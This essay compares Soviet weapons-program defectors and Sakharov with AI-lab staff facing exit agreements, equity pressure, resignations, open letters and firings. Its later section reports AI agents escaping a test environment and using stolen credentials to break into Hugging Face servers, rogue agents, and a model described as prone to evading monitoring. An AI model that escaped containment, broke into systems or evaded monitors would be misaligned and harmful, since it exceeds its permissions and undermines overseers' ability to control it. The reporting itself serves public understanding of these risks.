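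He told Connor (2003), in *Man versus microbe*, that the visit convinced him his 17 years in the program had been a mistake. He said he had first gone home to Kazakhstan, hoping to work for his newly independent country, but found that its officials also wanted biological weapons. The security services were following him and wanted to talk to him. In the autumn of 1992 he escaped to the United States, where the CIA questioned him for a year. He knew far more than Pasechnik about the program's scale because he had run one of its largest production plants.

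Alibek's account of his motives is believable but incomplete. He had known since at least 1990 that his government was lying about its own program, and he had delivered one of the lies himself. Learning the truth about the Americans removed his justification for the work, but he learned it in the same weeks that the Soviet Union collapsed and his career became uncertain. If his account is accurate, false briefings kept a very senior insider loyal for years.

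### Yeltsin's admission and the closed institutes

Russian President Boris Yeltsin privately told the Americans and British early in 1992 that the Soviets had lied to them. Yevstigneev and Yury Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, recommended continuing the program. Yeltsin instead outlawed such work by decree on April 11. He promised to fire both men but never did.

On August 24 the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that parts of the program seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. By then another scientist from Pasechnik's old institute had defected. The three governments met in Moscow in September and issued what became known as the trilateral statement. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) gives its text. Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its testing site and halved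 the number of people in military biological programs. It agreed to let foreign experts visit any non-military site at any time, take samples and interview the staff. Visits to military sites were left for further talks.

The officials who made these admissions may not have known everything. A senior American at the meeting told reporters he was not sure that the Russians he had dealt with knew all the facts (Dybvik, 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*).

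The visits did not last. A British minister told Parliament that experts had seen five non-military sites between November 1992 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1994). According to a later answer (Hansard, 1999), the working group on military sites and other questions had met only twice, both times in 1994. Russian negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions before anyone could enter a military site, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia's military biological institutes were still as secret as in Soviet times. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have gone back to calling the program purely defensive. According to Pandora Report's *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), they again blame contaminated meat for a deadly 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Yeltsin had admitted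 came from weapons work.

### Sakharov and the bomb tests

A Soviet weapons scientist could sometimes argue with the country's leaders and keep his job. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did so for about ten years.

Sakharov began with an official assignment. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb program, asked him for an article attacking a new American "clean bomb", which was supposed to produce less fallout. Sakharov calculated that even a clean bomb would release enough radioactive carbon per megaton to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years, according to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, part of an online history by the American Institute of Physics. Like John Gofman later, he assumed that even very small doses do some harm. The article was useful propaganda, but its reasoning applied equally to Soviet bombs.

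In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a Kremlin meeting that he was ending a pause in nuclear testing. Only Sakharov openly objected, saying that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. According to the biographical site sakharov.space, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" and not the head of the government if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov then obeyed and helped prepare the tests, including that October's 50-megaton explosion, the largest ever. By his own figure of 6,600 deaths per megaton, that explosion would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

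The next year Sakharov tried desperately to stop a test he considered technically pointless, and failed. He wept, and later called it the most terrible lesson of his life. But in 1963 he had some success when he urged the leadership to accept an American proposal for a treaty banning all tests except those underground. He stayed at the weapons laboratory partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in some future crisis. The same belief kept Lyndon Johnson's doubters in office during the Vietnam War, although Sakharov, unlike most of them, could point to a result.

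His influence did not last. In 1967 he sent the leadership a secret memorandum supporting an American proposal to halt work on missile defenses. He also wrote an article on the subject for the open press, but officials called it "unsuitable for publication", according to AIP's *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*. When he wrote to the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to defend imprisoned dissidents, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons said Sakharov was a good scientist but muddleheaded in politics. Time's *Sakharov* reports that the ministry then demoted him and cut his pay by nearly half.

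In May 1968 Sakharov finished an essay on peace and intellectual freedom, which circulated in typescript and reached *The New York Times* in July. The authorities then barred him from all secret work. In Physics Today's *Special Issue* (1990), an American physicist recalled asking after Sakharov at a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968. His Soviet host advised him not to ask, or the KGB might visit him. In January 1980, after Sakharov had condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he lived under guard until December 1986.

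Most governments would have withdrawn Sakharov's clearance in 1968. He had published an essay abroad without permission, and it drew on his thinking about missile defense, the subject of a secret memorandum he had just written. The pay cut is harder to defend because it followed a private letter about prisoners. His exile without trial cannot be justified as protecting secrets he had last seen twelve years earlier.

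### Why Sakharov could speak and Pasechnik could not

Sakharov's standing protected him in part because he was hard to replace. The state had made him a full member of the Academy of Sciences at 32 and given him its highest civilian honor three times, and he could raise objections with Khrushchev in person. His protection had weakened by the mid-1960s, when he and his closest colleagues had finished their main weapons work. Pasechnik was important too, but he was one of several institute directors, and Biopreparat replaced him with a man who had run part of his institute's weapons testing.

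Sakharov's subject, nuclear testing, helped him at least as much as his rank did. Everyone knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and its diplomats were openly negotiating over tests, so a scientist could recommend a test ban as sound Soviet policy. But recommending that the country obey the Biological Weapons Convention would have implied that it was violating the treaty. Khrushchev had also relaxed censorship and freed many of Stalin's prisoners, which gave Sakharov some reason to hope the leadership would listen. Brezhnev's government, which founded Biopreparat, was less tolerant.

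### Was defection really the only outlet?

Some people in and around Biopreparat objected without defecting. For years, Pasechnik argued for civilian research. According to Domaradskij, a faction in the Defense Ministry in the late 1960s thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. It was apparently safer for insiders to question whether the weapons were useful than whether they were legal or right. In January 1990, Karpov's Foreign Ministry clashed with the Defense Ministry in papers for the Party leadership about biological weapons, then backed down. Karpov evidently knew the truth four months before he received Alibek's denial, but he did not make it public.

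Quiet refusals and transfers are much harder to find. They may still have happened, since a scientist who wanted to move could plead ill health or a sick parent, and nobody would record the real reason. But many people had little wish to leave. Pasechnik remembered colleagues saying cynically that the work paid well and that they saw no reason to change it.

Scientists had more options when the Soviet Union collapsed. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat before he fled, and fled only when he felt unsafe in both Russia and Kazakhstan. Lev Sandakhchiev, the head of Vector, stayed and opened his institute to Western scientists. Miller's *From bioweapons lab a formula for peace* credits this openness with preserving the institute and keeping its staff from Iranian recruiters. Sandakhchiev could open the institute because the government had changed its policy, so his openness in the 1990s does not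 show that he could have objected in the 1980s.

Speaking out remained dangerous after 1991. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the separate chemical weapons program, revealed in a Moscow newspaper in 1992 that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets. Vladimir Uglev, who had helped design the weapons, came forward in early 1993 and relied on his immunity as an elected local councilor (Waller, 2016, *Post Soviet Sakharovs*). In December 1992, eight months after Yeltsin's decree, Urban filmed at Pasechnik's old institute. The new director told him that the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons, but another scientist there whispered to him not to believe it.

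Until the Soviet state began to fall apart, defection was the only known way for anyone at Biopreparat to get an objection to people who would act on it. Staff could object in other ways, and by 1992 they could also leave without defecting. Defection was open to very few of them. A director who traveled to conferences could walk into an embassy, but most of his staff could not.

### How far to trust the defectors

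Other evidence supports Pasechnik and Alibek's central claim that civilian institutes were secretly developing weapons. Their accounts agreed, Russia admitted an offensive program in 1992, and visits over the next two years confirmed what Western governments believed. Alibek also recalled that in 1986 or 1987 the government began asking whether it could open some facilities without revealing their purpose, which fits Soviet documents on the Politburo's discussions in November 1986.

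Some of Alibek's other claims have not held up. He said that in the late 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing long-range missiles to carry biological weapons to the United States. Leitenberg rejects this, noting that Alibek did not mention it when American intelligence first questioned him and that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Soviet engineers had started such a project in the 1970s but never finished it. Leitenberg also dismisses as spurious the suggestion in Alibek's memoir that Soviet forces used a biological weapon near Stalingrad in 1942.

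Faulty memory, secondhand information and self-interest could all explain such errors. By 2003 Alibek was a professor of microbiology in Virginia who warned audiences about biological terrorism and called for stronger defenses. He stood to benefit professionally if the threat seemed frightening, though this doesn't prove that he exaggerated. Claims that appeared only after he became a public figure need more independent support than those he made in 1992.

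Even honest defectors could not have known everything. Zilinskas writes that Biopreparat's employees, including its managers, lacked the clearance to learn how the top leadership made its decisions. Estimates of the workforce vary, partly because they count different organizations. Urban gives 25,000 for Biopreparat, while Connor quotes an American expert's figure of perhaps 60,000 for the whole program.

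The biggest unknown is what the weapons were for. Alibek said the targets would have been large American cities and military bases. Many of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China instead. Leitenberg has suggested that if neither was the target, it must have been Europe. Military planners would know, but the officers and officials who ran the program have only denied that it existed or that it was offensive.

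## Contracts and equity: exit agreements at AI labs

An AI lab can ask departing employees to sign a contract promising silence, and it often controls when they can sell the shares they earned there. It cannot prosecute them for treason, as the Soviet state could when a scientist failed to return from a conference, and most of what they know is commercially sensitive rather than classified.

To enforce such a promise, a company normally has to sue, and the judge may rule against it. The company can avoid the courts if it still controls something the former employee owns. If a lab cancels a critic's shares, the critic has to sue a much richer opponent to get them back. The threat of cancellation can therefore work even if the company would lose the case, because few people will risk most of their savings on a lawsuit.

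A nondisparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticize a company, even by stating true and public facts. Such agreements are common outside AI. Shen (2024), an attorney who opposes them, writes in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that employers have included them in separation agreements as standard for years. The employer usually offers severance pay in return, often a few weeks' or months' salary. An employee can refuse to sign and lose only the severance. OpenAI's exit agreements were unusual because employees who refused to sign risked losing pay they had already earned.

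### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI employees received much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule set by the contract. People in the technology industry generally see vested equity, like salary already paid, as something an employer cannot take back.

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the company's exit papers, or signed and later broke the terms. The terms forbade them to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

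According to a comment in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, an online forum discussion, OpenAI's employment contract mentioned only that people who left without signing a "general release" would forfeit their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events. Employees learned when they left that OpenAI's release included a lifelong ban on criticism.

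The commenter thought the ban was unenforceable because contract law generally does not let one side add surprise terms without giving something new in return, and OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. But the commenter had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ.

Departing staff had little time to get advice. Company rules allowed 60 days for signing the release, but in at least two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another representative told someone who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity".

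One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he could not take part in future tender offers. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. Since OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, a person excluded from these sales could hold equity worth millions of dollars on paper for years without being able to turn it into cash.

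The ban on mentioning the agreement probably misled the public more than the ban on criticism did. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 30 of them have serious worries, and 20 of those 30 would speak up if they could. If they are free to speak, outsiders hear 20 warnings, and 10 of the 80 people who stay silent have serious worries. If all 100 sign the agreement and keep to it, outsiders hear no warnings, and 30 of the 100 silent people have serious worries. Outsiders who know about the agreement can allow for this, but those who don't know about it will take the silence as reassurance.

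After two senior safety researchers resigned that week, Piper called the agreement "a very clear reason" why former staff were not talking. It was surely one reason, and most people who received the papers signed them. But some may have had no complaint, and others may have worried about their careers or revealing confidential work.

### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the exit papers, although he believed he would lose his equity as a result.

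Kokotajlo explained his decision on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, after a user called simeon_c suggested that donors might repay some of what he had lost. Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but thought it was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million. At that ratio, the family would have been left with:

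$2,000,000 × 15/85 = about $350,000

This figure is rough because it combines Kokotajlo's estimate with a valuation that may date from a different time. He told the forum that his family was doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to keep his ability to criticize OpenAI in the future, but did not yet know what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was also not completely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

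One forum user asked whether Kokotajlo might have done more good by signing and giving the money away. A second replied that anyone who had promised not to criticize a leading AI company should probably not hold a senior position in AI safety or policy, so by refusing he had kept open a career that might be worth more than the money. A third suggested that donors would do better to fund a lawsuit, since a ruling against OpenAI would protect every former employee and would not let the company keep the equity it had taken.

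### The apology and the signatures

OpenAI first responded that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running the company and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

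Within days Vox obtained hundreds of pages of company documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI the power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and to decide who could sell in a tender offer.

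Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know about the terms. He approved the terms by signing the documents, but executives sign many long documents prepared by their lawyers, and he may not have read these closely. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for the company, because its staff were quoting the terms to departing employees that spring. In April 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor, and was supporting one side in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

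Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity could be true and still leave out much of the problem, because a company can exclude someone from every tender offer without canceling any shares. When Vox asked about this, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. That statement was not a promise, and in May 2024 the company still had the discretion its incorporation papers gave it.

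On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most of them from the ban on criticism and said it would drop the ban from future exit papers. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity, but he had refused to sign before he had that assurance.

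OpenAI obtained these promises, by its own account, without ever canceling anyone's equity. This was suppression because it kept criticism from the public, but it did not depend on retaliating against anyone. Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaks did more to end the practice than any known objection inside the company.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI's concessions in May concerned public criticism of the company. In June, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements also discouraged staff from talking to the government. A follow-up letter dated July 1 came from "one or more" anonymous people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

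Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations. The bans on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees also had to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, waive the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers, and keep the agreements themselves secret. Federal statutes void some clauses of this kind, but employees who do not know that may obey them anyway.

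The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, also alleged in The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. If he was right, OpenAI was relying on state power after all, by warning staff that prosecutors might treat a report to the government as theft.

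OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms from its departure process. A general policy may not reassure someone whose own contract requires the company's consent to report. When the *Post* reported on the complaint in July, it could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation. In a letter to Altman dated August 1, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it. He also asked for copies of the revised agreements.

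### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, had also asked some departing staff not to criticize it. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, acknowledged on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had routinely put nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, so an employee who refused to sign could lose severance pay but not shares earned over several years.

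McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had recognized these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since June 1. That was about two weeks after Piper's first article, so the scandal at OpenAI probably prompted the review. He said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them.

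Another forum user strongly disputed the word "unclear". The user wrote that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign an agreement that plainly forbade mentioning the clause, and that none of the agreements the user had seen was ambiguous. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential nondisparagement agreements, and meant only that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. This was a real concession, but it also showed that the original statement had been too favorable to the company.

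Anthropic's promise not to enforce was also narrower than OpenAI's release. McCandlish referred to safety concerns, so a former employee criticizing Anthropic's treatment of staff or its business dealings could not be sure the promise applied. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honor mutual agreements.

### Trade secrets and criticism

Every large lab has some information it should keep confidential, and nondisclosure agreements help protect it. An engineer who joins a competitor could bring training methods that took the first lab years to develop, and a published security flaw could help thieves steal a model. One researcher in the discussion of Kokotajlo's case said he had signed OpenAI nondisclosure agreements at least three times, once just to give a talk at its office. He thought they were reasonable because they did not stop him from discussing things he had learned elsewhere.

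A former employee who publishes the recipe for training an unreleased model breaches confidentiality. A nondisparagement agreement protects the company's reputation, so it could also forbid the employee from writing, based on a public safety report, that the company released its model too soon, even though this reveals no secret.

Companies have reasons to want nondisparagement agreements. An angry former employee can tell one side of a dispute over a dismissal, and the company often cannot answer without exposing private personnel matters or inviting a lawsuit. A mutual agreement may simply end the quarrel. But a company can already sue over damaging falsehoods, so the agreement mainly adds control over opinions and true statements. That control is hard to justify at a lab whose chief executive has told Congress that his industry could do the world significant harm.

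The distinction is less clear in practice than on paper. Another participant in the same discussion replied that many people who have signed nondisclosure agreements are unsure what they cover, and so say almost nothing about the company. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind blamed confidentiality agreements in a June 2024 open letter on the right to warn, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. By then, OpenAI had promised to drop its ban on criticism. A lab could reduce the confusion by listing what is secret, or by stating that former staff may describe a risk in general terms without giving technical details.

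### How unsold shares discourage criticism

Even without any clause, people who own shares in a company have a reason not to damage it, and at AI labs the sums are exceptionally large. OpenAI has about 4,000 employees, and their stock options averaged $1.5 million a person, or about $6 billion in total, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*, which cites data from the research firm Equilar. Adjusted for inflation, the average was seven times what Google's employees received before its shares began trading in 2004.

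Criticizing the company could cost a shareholder money by lowering the share price or by provoking the company to block the sale of her shares. Suppose a former engineer holds shares worth $2 million. She thinks that publishing a warning would lower their price by 1 percent and create a 5 percent chance that the company would never let her sell.

| Her position | Shares she holds | Expected loss from a blocked sale | Loss from a lower price | Total |
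|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has not been able to sell | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| She has sold three-quarters in a tender offer | $500,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| The company is listed and she can sell freely, but has kept her shares | $2,000,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that most of the pressure comes from the company's control over sales, not from the share price. They also show why tender offers matter, since people who have sold some of their shares are in a better financial position to quarrel with a former employer. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion.

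An upcoming tender offer can increase the pressure, though. Someone who has waited three years to sell and expects an offer next month has a strong reason to delay a warning until afterwards. If the company holds such sales regularly and decides each time who may take part, people who still own shares may keep delaying their warnings.

A stock market listing would largely remove that control, because shareholders could sell to anyone. Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before selling, and the price may fall in that time. A former employee who knows of an undisclosed danger may also break insider trading law by selling before publishing a warning. A listing therefore helps critics most when their evidence is already public.

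Shares can also influence people who would never consciously keep quiet for money. A researcher whose family's financial future depends on a lab has a motive to believe that its safety plans are adequate. Speaking out may also reduce the wealth of friends who still work there. Boisjoly's neighbors similarly feared that they would lose their jobs because of his testimony.

In December 2025 OpenAI told staff that they would no longer have to work there for six months before any equity vested. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also means that employees who resign early on principle lose less money, provided that their vested equity really is safe.

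Employees have also complained about OpenAI's control over whether they can donate their equity. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* describes staff raising the matter in internal messages and company meetings after an indefinite hold on donations. Their complaints suggest that control over equity can cause resentment even among people who do not want to spend it on themselves.

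### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In November 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that researchers at Google DeepMind had contracts forbidding them to criticize the company even after they left. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), many had agreed to this as a condition of being hired. They therefore gave up the right to criticize the company before they had seen anything inside the lab that they might object to. Google's shares have traded publicly for more than twenty years, so a public listing alone does not prevent a company from using such clauses.

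Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Researchers petitioned their managers to remove it. Google answered that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes the change only as an easing of terms for new hires.

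If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose little by deleting it from existing contracts. While the clause remains, future managers could decide to enforce it, and a researcher deciding whether to publish a warning has to consider that possibility. One employee argued that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may instead have kept the clause because its lawyers are reluctant to reopen thousands of contracts, but OpenAI released most of its former staff by sending them a message.

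It is unclear how many people at DeepMind still have the old terms, or how many former OpenAI and Anthropic employees remain under mutual agreements. The public learned of all three companies' clauses only after current or former employees or forum users complained about them.

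## Resignations, open letters and dismissals at AI labs

Employees of AI labs have publicly criticized their employers despite these contracts and financial pressures. Some resigned and explained why, while others kept their jobs and signed open letters with colleagues. The hardest cases to judge are those where a lab dismissed a critic and gave a reason other than the criticism.

### Resigning in public

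In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the superalignment team. The team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike posted "I resigned" immediately after Sutskever announced his departure.

Three days later Leike gave his reasons on X. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The year before, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured up to that point. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team that week, and Leike took a similar job at Anthropic before the end of the month.

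Six months before Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI, its board tried to remove Altman, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats instead. Lawfare argued that outsiders could see that affair as ordinary corporate politics, but that this became harder after the two men left, because OpenAI was arguably the best place for people with their worries to work. The argument is stronger for Leike than for Sutskever, who did not criticize the company when he left.

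Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience when he left Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and can keep improving itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they wanted to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

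That belief is also Anthropic's best defense. If other companies will build such systems anyway, a careful lab may do more good by competing than by stopping. But every lab can reason this way about the others, which leads to the race Coxon described.

Several researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings before. This time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure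 and fear of less responsible competitors.

Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, and colleagues who share a workplace may also share its mistakes. Still, estimates like Hubinger's are not unique to Anthropic. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of a comparable disaster from losing control of advanced AI at 10 percent. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful than his percentage because he was in a position to know whether Anthropic had one. By speaking up, he and Marks also let any colleagues with private doubts know that they were not alone. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had trouble learning that others shared their doubts.

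Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and neither company immediately commented. On September 12, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited him with bringing Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill on safety testing. Senators seldom agree on a bill within a few days, so these three had probably been negotiating before he posted. His resignation may have made an agreement easier to announce.

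David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He criticized OpenAI's working habits more than its goals. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The company expected to fix problems as they appeared, but he thought this would fail once AI systems could act on their own for long periods. He thought new laws alone would not be enough, and he wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

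OpenAI answered that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. That does not settle the dispute, because a company can improve its practices and still launch products faster than it learns to make them safe. NASA similarly strengthened its leak test while it kept flying the shuttle with damaged O-rings.

### From 13 signatures to more than 1,300

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

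The signers wanted labs to stop using contracts to forbid criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with a lab's board, regulators and an independent organization. Their most contentious request was that labs not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A lab could reasonably object that this left each employee to decide when the other channels had failed and which secrets the public needed to know.

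Platformer criticized the signers for calling the labs reckless without offering many details. The signers could reply that their confidentiality agreements kept them from giving more. But outsiders could not check the warning, so they had to decide how much to trust the signers.

OpenAI had already made its concessions on exit agreements before the letter appeared, and had set up a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors a week before the letter. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he would have relied on former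 colleagues for anything more recent.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. That was a hundred times as many people as had signed the 2024 letter to ask for protection when they gave warnings. The 2026 signers were giving a warning themselves, though they asked for the means to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate halt.

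The July letter is probably *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. If so, they supplied about 30 percent of the signatures and made up roughly one in ten of the company's employees, assuming it still had about 4,000. Because so many signed, each of them was at less risk of retaliation.

### What the labs did that summer and autumn

The labs had other reasons to slow down. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models, and the two announcements came about a week apart. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards.

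Nolan writes that the two labs also took steps to pause training, partly in response to employees' concerns. The break-ins would have been reason enough to pause, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. The pause was also limited. OpenAI told reporters in September that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest released model.

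That August, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading such duties across a company can bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but it can also leave nobody with enough authority to stop a launch.

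On September 12, a few days after Coxon's posts, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. By early October the company had canceled its latest model because of safety problems in testing, stopped training its most advanced models, and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Robinson's essay cannot explain decisions that OpenAI made before he published it. Coxon's resignation came early enough to have had some influence, but so did the July letter and the break-ins.

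### Three firings at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work".

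Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published a detailed report in late August. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

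Korbak and Balesni also studied monitorability, the extent to which a model's written reasoning reveals plans to deceive people or break rules. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can check it for signs of such plans. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said the company had acknowledged that Astra would be less monitorable and more prone to evading monitoring. The researchers' subject had therefore become a public embarrassment for OpenAI before it fired them.

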